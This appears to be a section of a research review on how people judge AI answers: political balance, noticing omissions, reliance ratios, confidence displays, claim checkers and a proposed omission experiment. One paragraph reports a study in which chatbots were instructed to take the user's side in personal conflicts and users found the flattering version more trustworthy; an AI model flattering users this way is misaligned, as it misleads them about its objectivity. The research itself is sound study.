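*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers, including balanced ones, to questions based on Reddit posts about 20 political issues, such as abortion and gun control. The researchers chose issues that depend more on values than on facts, so the study provides evidence about tone and selection but little about how people rate true conclusions.

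Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer about each. Some answers were ordinary replies from five AI models. GPT-5.4 wrote the others, following instructions either to write from one side's perspective or to give each side a short paragraph. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
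|---|---|---|
| Conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary reply | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary reply | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary reply | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Readers on either side approved of a balanced answer 0.06 points less than one that gave only their own side, and 0.21 points more than one that gave only the other side. Their fairness ratings differed even less between balanced answers and those that left out their opponents' arguments. Average agreement that an answer was fair was at most 2 per cent lower for the balanced ones.

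Participants may have taken "fair" to mean little more than "good". Their ratings of approval, fairness, bias and summary quality tended to rise and fall together, and Stray and colleagues conclude that all of them measure a form of approval driven by ideology. Participants also rated whether an answer was biased against their view but not whether it was biased in favour of it, so they could report favourable bias only in a written comment.

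These comments are the best evidence of what people object to. The researchers selected the answers that a participant had rated very low across all the questions, then used a language model to sort the comments by complaint. One comment could contain several complaints.

| Complaint, as a share of disliked answers | Ordinary replies | One side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |
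| Oversimplified | 43% | 39% | 45% |
| Advocacy instead of neutral analysis | 24% | 27% | 22% |
| No evidence or citations | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Ignored evidence against its conclusion | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Biased sources | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Participants strongly disliked only 7 per cent of ordinary replies, 14 per cent of one-sided answers and 4 per cent of balanced ones. They therefore both strongly disliked and complained of one-sidedness in about 3.4 per cent of ordinary replies (0.07 × 0.49), 8.4 per cent of one-sided answers and 1.8 per cent of balanced ones. Readers responded to the selection of material, but few objected strongly even when one side was missing entirely. These figures leave out milder criticism from people who gave middling ratings.

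Complaints about omitted evidence were much rarer. By the same calculation, about 1 in 180 ordinary replies drew both a strong dislike and a complaint that it ignored contrary evidence. Noticing a missing study takes more specific knowledge than noticing that one side of a debate is missing. About 1 in 700 replies drew both a strong dislike and a complaint about biased sources, perhaps because chatbot replies gave readers few sources to object to.

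Some readers objected to balance itself. One said of a balanced answer about school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when the answer gave both sides instead of only theirs. On questions of value, these readers may simply dislike hearing from their opponents. But a reader would be right to complain about an answer on the supplement that gave one paragraph to the small trials and one to the large trial, because that could make the evidence look evenly divided when it isn't.

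People also see objectivity in personal advice that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People trusted the approving version more, and some described it as "objective" and "fair", but participants used such words about equally often for both versions. Since both had instructions to take a side, participants' impressions of objectivity seem to have been a poor guide to how objective either version was.

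### AI and human summaries of the same records

There is little evidence that people see less bias in a text because they believe a machine wrote it. Li and Aral's experiment and the research on AI-written news found no consistent effect on trust or credibility, which is evidence against a large general advantage for machines. Few studies seem to have compared perceived bias directly.

In one of the most closely related experiments, reported in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI-written and clinician-written summaries of simulated patient records. The AI summary had the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. In those cases, raters generally described the AI summaries as clear, neutral and accurate, and said some of the clinicians' summaries lacked detail or context. One clinician's summary had a significant omission.

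The praise for neutrality comes only from cases where raters preferred the AI summary, so it doesn't show that AI summaries seemed more neutral overall. The raters could also compare each summary with the full record, so they were judging the selection of material as well as its tone. Readers of a search report can seldom judge that selection.

### Noticing a missing viewpoint

*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether readers notice what is missing. In the experiment, 27 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated answers to ten questions on broad or disputed subjects. Each question had three answers. One covered several viewpoints equally, another mentioned several but elaborated on only one, and the third gave a single viewpoint.

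For a question about how Watergate affected Richard Nixon's legacy, the balanced answer described the damage to his reputation and its partial recovery later, while the single-viewpoint answer described only the damage. Each person saw one version per question and rated it on a four-point scale for diversity of viewpoints, clarity about the different viewpoints, balance and overall satisfaction.

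The version readers saw had a medium-sized effect on their ratings of diversity and clarity, and a smaller one on their ratings of balance. Readers were also more satisfied with answers they considered balanced (r = 0.785). Covering the viewpoints evenly showed no effect in the statistical analysis (p = 1.000 on every measure), but this is probably an artefact. The experiment had no version that was balanced but lacked diversity, so the analysis could not properly separate the effects of balance and diversity.

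In a parallel experiment on false statements and invalid sources, 96 participants saw correct or incorrect answers, with or without a source. Any source given for an incorrect answer was invalid. One incorrect answer recommended a region of Spain for its Malbec wine, which the region does not produce. Łajewska and colleagues report that people could not reliably recognise the errors, and that a missing or invalid source did not reduce their confidence. However, their table gives a p-value of 0.014 for the effect of errors on perceived correctness, which would normally count as significant, so participants may have been slightly able to spot them.

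Readers noticed missing viewpoints more easily than false statements, contrary to what research on omission neglect might suggest, because the task made the omissions unusually visible. The researchers asked about diversity and balance after every answer, and each person saw complete and incomplete answers in the same session. Both encourage people to think about what an answer lacks. One of the questions asked for the pros and cons of labelling genetically modified food, so a reader could tell that an answer was incomplete without knowing anything about the subject.

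Łajewska and colleagues call their work preliminary and acknowledge that the flaws they planted were isolated and easy to detect. The experiment shows that people can recognise a one-sided answer when asked to look for one, but it does not show whether they would do so unprompted, or whether they would notice that an answer that looks balanced omits the most important study.

### Telling readers what is missing

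A system could instead tell readers about the gap. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested this with pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. Participants chose which they trusted more, then saw the same pair with an explanation attached to each answer and chose again. There were three kinds of explanation:

- source explanations listed the passages behind an answer, or warned that it had no traceable origin
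- grounding explanations linked each statement to its passage, or warned that readers could not check the claims
- coverage explanations reported that an answer covered several aspects of the subject, or that it dealt with only one and might miss important points on a named topic

Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. They switched from the worse answer to the better one in 27 comparisons with grounding explanations, 23 with source explanations and 19 with coverage explanations. These 69 reversals explain only part of the increase of 81, so in at least 12 comparisons participants must have gone from no preference to trusting the better answer more.

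The ranking is far from certain because there were only 100 comparisons of each kind. The gap between 27 and 19 could be due to chance even if all the comparisons were independent. They were not independent, because only 21 people took part and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The paper's introduction also says that sources had the strongest effect, but its results put grounding first.

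Coverage explanations may have added less because readers could already see how broad an answer was. The questions for coverage explanations were also often matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film, while those for grounding explanations were more factual. Some participants did not want a broad answer. One objected that a broader answer was unhelpful because the question had asked specifically about meat dishes.

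The explanations were always accurate, because the researchers had made the worse answers themselves and knew what was wrong with them. A real search system can only warn about a gap it has detected. It might detect that its answer omits a topic covered in the sources it retrieved, but it can't name a trial it never found. When it has missed something, an explanation that the answer "covers multiple aspects" could falsely reassure users.

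### Hiding false statements

Some systems could deliberately create gaps by removing statements they rate as likely to be false. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared removing such statements with marking them. Its 148 participants, all colleagues at IBM, each read four short AI-written biographies of people who were almost always unfamiliar to them. The biographies contained an average of 34 factual claims, about 15 of which human annotators had labelled false. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after reading all four.

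| Version | Trust | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| False content highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 3.39 |
| True content highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| False content replaced with "[..]" | 3.87 | 3.07 |
| False content made vague | 3.87 | 3.43 |

Removing the false content or making it vague raised trust by 0.65 points compared with the original text. Readers were right to trust these versions more, because they were more accurate. Readers of the version with "[..]" could see where something was missing, though not what it was. Vague wording was harder to detect. For example, a statement that someone moved to Paris in 1950 might become a statement that they moved to another country in the 1950s.

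Removing so much text did not significantly lower ratings of completeness. The version with visible gaps scored 0.38 points below the original, but with about 30 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of that size. Do and Geyer suggest that people did not know enough about the topics to notice which facts had been deleted, and that they might have rated the answers lower if they had known something critical was missing.

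After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They were right 86 per cent of the time with the gaps and 90 per cent with the vague wording, both significantly higher than the 66 per cent when orange highlighting marked the false content. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding false content also calibrates trust better than the original text, but participants who read the original text were right 78 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from either hiding group.

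The experiment did not test what happens when a system removes something true. The researchers used human labels to make sure they hid the right statements, and warn that an automatic system could remove valuable information by mistake. If such a system wrongly flagged and deleted the large trial of the supplement, readers would see a report with no obvious errors, and nothing in these results suggests they would trust it less.

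### Missing facts in medical texts

Researchers also seem to have run few experiments that deliberately leave something out of an AI summary and count how many readers notice. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where a missing allergy or test result can cause harm and researchers can check a summary against the patient's record.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of feedback on AI summaries of patients' charts. They mentioned missing and confusing information more often than invented content. *OmitEHR* (2026), which appears to draw on the same feedback, reports 46 omissions and 5 invented statements.

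*Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a trial of an AI assistant on 62 patients' charts. The summaries scored high for citing source documents in 85 per cent of cases, but 45 per cent scored negatively for omitting relevant information. The same clinical team judged both, and good citations did not stop them from noticing omissions. However, they were assessing a new tool and had the charts available, and reports like this include only the omissions that somebody noticed.

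Researchers have to plant errors to find out how many go unnoticed. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained planted errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error.

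*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in a study with planted errors, led by Biro, caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Members of the public reading about an unfamiliar subject would probably do worse, since they lack the physicians' training.

Software may not yet be able to detect omissions for readers. Fox and colleagues tested whether language models can detect them in AI-written notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single fact, gave the models the transcript and checked whether the models rated the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 across eight task setups when a fact was added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when one was missing.

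*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) explains that omissions are hard to detect because an omitted fact leaves no text in the summary to check. Fox and colleagues had more success when they had the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note than when they asked it whether anything was missing. Of the two versions of this method, the one that found more omissions flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes that had one and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the complete notes. If 30 per cent of notes had an omission, a note that passed this check would still have about a 22 per cent chance of having one.

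The method resembles the advice from consumer research to decide what matters before reading a description. It works well for a consultation because the transcript contains everything that was said. For a search report, a model could make its list from the pages the system retrieved, but this would show only what the report left out from those pages.

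## Experiments on relying on reports only when they are right

A design that raises trust in a search tool helps people when the tool is right and harms them when it is wrong. Trust ratings don't measure which effect is larger, so researchers give people questions with known answers and compare their decisions with those answers.

### Two ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer a question, show them an AI's advice and let them answer again. They set aside the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because someone who keeps the same answer could be relying on either. The other cases give two ratios:

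relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = times the person held firm / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose that in 40 cases a person's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 30 of them. The first ratio is then 30/40, or 0.75. In another 20 cases, the person's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, and the person keeps the right answer in 8, so the second ratio is 8/20, or 0.40. This is overreliance, because the person accepts most of the good advice but also gives up a correct answer in 12 of 20 cases.

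The person ends up right in 38 of the 60 cases, far better than the 20 they would have got right alone but slightly worse than the AI's 40. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The person would have met this standard by holding firm in 11 of the 20 cases.

If a new design raises trust and changes the ratios to 0.90 and 0.20, the person's correct answers rise from 38 to 40. With a worse tool, which is right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements, correct answers would fall from 31 to 26 after the same change in behaviour.

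The ratios also show how well people tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches at random in 70 per cent of disagreements will score about 0.70 and 0.30, which add up to 1. The person in the example scores 1.15 in total, only a little better than switching at random.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half of the time. The ratios were 0.30 and 0.72, meaning that people switched to the AI's answer in 30 per cent of cases when it was right and kept their own in 72 per cent when it was wrong. The researchers take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (28 per cent) as when it was right, so they mostly just kept their first answer.

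When the system highlighted the words behind its advice, the first ratio rose to 0.39 and the second hardly changed. Trust stayed at about 4.4 out of 7, so a trust survey would not have shown the improvement. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

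The ratios leave out some harmful cases. Someone who already believes the blood-pressure supplement works before reading the misleading report falls outside both ratios, even if the report persuades them to order a bottle. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, adds that little research has examined how valid these measures are across different subjects.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

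*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) varied the parts of an AI answer independently. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta gave a correct or a wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. They could open the links but could not search for themselves, and nobody told them that half of the answers were wrong.

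| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct decisions overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links on their own made people agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones. The links added about 11 seconds per question when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong.

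People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare correct ones because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each question correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already thought. Participants didn't give their own answers before seeing Theta's, so the experiment can't distinguish relying on Theta from happening to agree with it.

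The links were also better than many that real tools provide. All were real and relevant, and most of the information in them was accurate. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still decided correctly only 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who saw links but opened none. Those who opened links may have been more careful anyway.

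Adding links also made participants more confident when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation. Their confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although only 31.8 per cent of them decided correctly.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. The researchers had not added the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier in other ways.

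*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that explanations did not help people override wrong advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points overall, but people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

Which design is best depends on how often the tool is right. If a is the share of its answers that are correct, links alone lead to more correct decisions than links with an explanation when

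73.4a + 31.8(1 − a) > 79.9a + 23.1(1 − a)

This holds only if a is below about 0.57. If the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, people would decide correctly in about 69 per cent of cases with links alone and 74 per cent with both.

Experiments in which half of the answers are wrong favour designs that make people more sceptical. If a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, a design that lowers users' accuracy by one percentage point when the tool is right has to raise it by nine points when the tool is wrong to keep overall accuracy the same. A smaller gain may be enough in medicine, where acting on a wrong answer can do more harm than ignoring a correct one.

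### Choosing a car with an older model

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, an early experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, shows how much people can lose when they do not check an AI tool's answers. The researchers asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. One group used an ordinary search engine, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, the most advanced OpenAI model available to the researchers in spring 2023.

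People with the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for the search group. In the first four choices, both groups were right more than 90 per cent of the time. In the fifth, the tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47 per cent of its users chose correctly, compared with 93 per cent of the search group.

Thirty of the tool's 51 users asked it only one question about the fifth pair. All 23 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and all 7 who received a correct one chose the right car. Yet the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, so the misled users seem not to have noticed the error.

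In a second experiment, 120 people used a tool built on GPT-3. Some saw no colours, some saw a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50 per cent or less, and others also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the hard choice, 26 per cent chose correctly without colours, 53 per cent with red alone and 58 per cent with both. The colours did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the easy choices.

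People with colours also searched more, and some of the extra searching was unnecessary. Among those who began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 with colours asked a useful follow-up question on an easy choice, when the first answer was right, and 15 of 31 did on the hard choice. Without colours, 2 of 19 did on each choice.

However, checking was unusually effective in this experiment because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the hard pair. The colours therefore appeared where the errors were, and asking again would normally produce the right figures. A real tool can assign high confidence to a wrong number or give the same wrong number twice.

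### Confidence displays and reminders

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used a model's own confidence estimates, including some that were high when the answer was wrong. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search Google. One group saw no confidence information. Each of the other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words.

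None of the displays improved accuracy. People were right 65.7 per cent of the time without a display and between 61.7 and 64.8 per cent with one, and they took about as long either way. The shaded words raised agreement with correct answers from 82.7 to 88.6 per cent, but also raised agreement with wrong ones from 51.7 to 57.3 per cent. People rejected 23.4 per cent of correct answers with the single score, compared with 17.3 per cent without a display, although the difference could be due to chance.

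The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it searched the web for about 25 per cent of questions, compared with 34 per cent in the group without a display, and were less likely to click on links. One person who saw the diagram felt no need to verify the answer because the tool had summarised "all key information". In terms of the cost model, the diagram made a fault seem less likely without making the answer more accurate.

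A plain reminder may do better. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered questions, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half of the time, and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a sentence reminding them to verify it. Others saw uncertain words highlighted, or had to work out the recommended answer from the reasoning. The measure of success was

appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed / share of wrong advice followed

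On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, only the reminder improved this ratio significantly. It seemed to reduce both overreliance and wrongful rejection. The other two designs helped people resist wrong advice but also seemed to make them reject more correct advice, though that increase could be due to chance. None of the designs clearly helped when people had to estimate a quantity.

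The reminder takes only seconds to read, but the proportion of correct answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Across all groups, advice raised the proportion of correct answers on the logic questions from 36.0 to 46.1 per cent. It would have reached 62.1 per cent if people had always chosen the correct answer when either their own answer or the advice was right. The tasks had no cited pages, so the experiment can't show whether a reminder makes people open links. The paper warns that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

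The combined ratio can also be higher for someone who distrusts the reports, even if that person is right less often. The person who switched in 30 of 40 and 12 of 20 cases scores 0.75/0.60, or 1.25. Someone who switches in 4 of the 40 and 1 of the 20 scores 0.10/0.05, or 2, but is right in 23 of the 60 cases, compared with 38 for the first person. Reporting Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios separately would reveal the problem.

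### Delays and first attempts

Slowing people down might also make them think more carefully. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six ways of slowing or limiting a chatbot with 24 people. One design showed the chatbot's answer for only 15 seconds at a time, and another made users draft their own reply first. All six made tasks take more time and effort. People felt more ownership of the result, but these were short writing tasks with no right answer, so the study provides no evidence about accuracy.

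Chen and Gero also considered long delays, but decided that they were out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that longer waits did not detectably improve users' votes for answers, and that long waits made users less likely to keep asking questions. That would hurt readers of search reports, since asking another question is one of the few ways to discover an omission.

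According to Chen and Gero, Zhi and colleagues found that people who started a task before getting AI help could think more critically if they had enough time. Making a first attempt, or listing what a good answer needs, might also help readers notice omissions. But *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) warns that measures that force people to think can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

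### Claim checkers and opposing arguments

An automatic claim checker searches for evidence about a statement and judges whether it is true. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested one at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The checker judged 87.7 per cent correctly, compared with 75.1 per cent for people working alone. However, people did better on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident.

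The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the checker's output for these difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. When the checker's verdict was right, people who saw only this evidence judged 79.3 per cent of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0 per cent, compared with 61.5. (The two figures for people without help imply an overall score of about 67 per cent, not 69.3, so the exact gain is uncertain.)

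Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. This fits Irons and colleagues' finding that people accepted far more wrong answers when they read an AI's explanation than when they read passages from the source.

Jain and colleagues also showed one group two full arguments from the checker, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. These did not mislead people, but they did not help them either, even when the checker's own verdict was right. People may have ignored the arguments.

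The benefit of showing evidence did not last. In a later round, raters had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. Readers who often check sources may therefore gain little from a tool that helps beginners.

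Participants judged about 14 difficult sentences an hour. At that speed, checking all 142 statements in an average GPT-5 research report would take ten hours. People could save time by checking only the statements on which the checker had low confidence, which made up 15 per cent of the sentences in the study. If the proportion were the same in the report, they would have about 21 statements to check, which would take an hour and a half. The study's best result, 91.3 per cent, came from dividing the work this way, but several people had voted on each difficult sentence.

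Other checkers compare statements only with the sources they cite. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes one for scientific manuscripts. In a test on eight papers, the checker gave the right verdict for 71 per cent of 145 claim-source pairs. It labelled 25 of 118 supported claims as only partly supported, so a reader who followed its verdicts would doubt roughly a fifth of the supported claims.

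The tool usually took about 11 minutes per paper. In a separate test of 992 references, it could find the full text of only 58 per cent, and of 35 per cent of those in biomedicine. Mocan and colleagues asked 11 reviewers what they thought of the tool but did not test whether it led to better decisions.

### When the fault is an omission

The main objection to these experiments is that most use short answers that are either right or wrong. When a long report misleads by omission, the correct response may be to accept its facts, doubt its conclusion and search for more information, rather than accept or reject the whole report.

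The objection is partly mistaken. A reader of a misleading report can still make a right or wrong decision, for example about whether to buy the supplement, and the two ratios apply to that decision. The more serious problem is that most of these experiments make an answer wrong by including a false statement, which a reader can expose by opening a good source or thinking the question through. Results on links, quotations and claim checkers may therefore not apply to omissions.

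A better test would use several versions of the same report. For the supplement, one version could describe the large trial and all the small ones. Another could leave out a small trial that hardly affects the conclusion, and a third could leave out the large trial. All three would have the same length, tone and quality of citations. Readers would estimate the supplement's effect before and after reading, and could search a fixed collection of pages that includes every trial.

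*To Rely or Not to Rely?* uses a measure for numerical estimates that would suit this test:

weight given to the report = (final estimate − first estimate) / (report's figure − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the report, and 1 means they adopted its figure. Suppose readers first expect a fall of 3 millimetres. The complete report implies 0.5, and they revise their estimate to 1, which is a weight of 0.8. The report without the large trial implies 4.9, and they revise their estimate to 4.5, which is a weight of about 0.8. These readers rely on the misleading report as much as on the complete one. Calibrated readers would give the misleading report less weight, because they would notice that all its trials were small or find the large trial themselves.

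The weight becomes unstable when a reader's first estimate is close to the report's figure. One participant in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* changed an estimate from 600 to 4,480 after receiving advice of 544, which gives a weight of about −69. Researchers should therefore also report how far the final estimates are from the best available answer. In the example, the final estimates are 0.5 millimetres too high for readers of the complete report and 4 millimetres too high for readers of the misleading one.

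The researchers would wait until people had decided before asking them whether important evidence was missing, since asking earlier would prompt them to look for it. If 24 per cent of people who read the misleading report said yes, and 18 per cent of people who read the complete report said so too, only the difference of 6 percentage points would reflect people actually noticing the omission. An experiment would need about 720 readers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, far more than most of the studies in this section had.

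The results should also include time spent searching, because a prompt that leads everyone to search for 15 minutes might help people who have the misleading report while wasting everyone else's time. The version that omits the unimportant trial would show whether readers react to any omission or only to omissions that matter. Several experts would have to agree beforehand on which omissions matter, by estimating the effect with and without each trial.

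A simpler experiment could adapt a task from *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026). Participants have 15 minutes to summarise an article with help from an AI that may make mistakes, and they are not allowed to use a search engine. Researchers could have the AI leave out a decisive paragraph instead of stating something false. They would know exactly what was missing, and every participant could find it by reading the article. This would test omissions made while summarising, but not those caused by a search failing to find a page.
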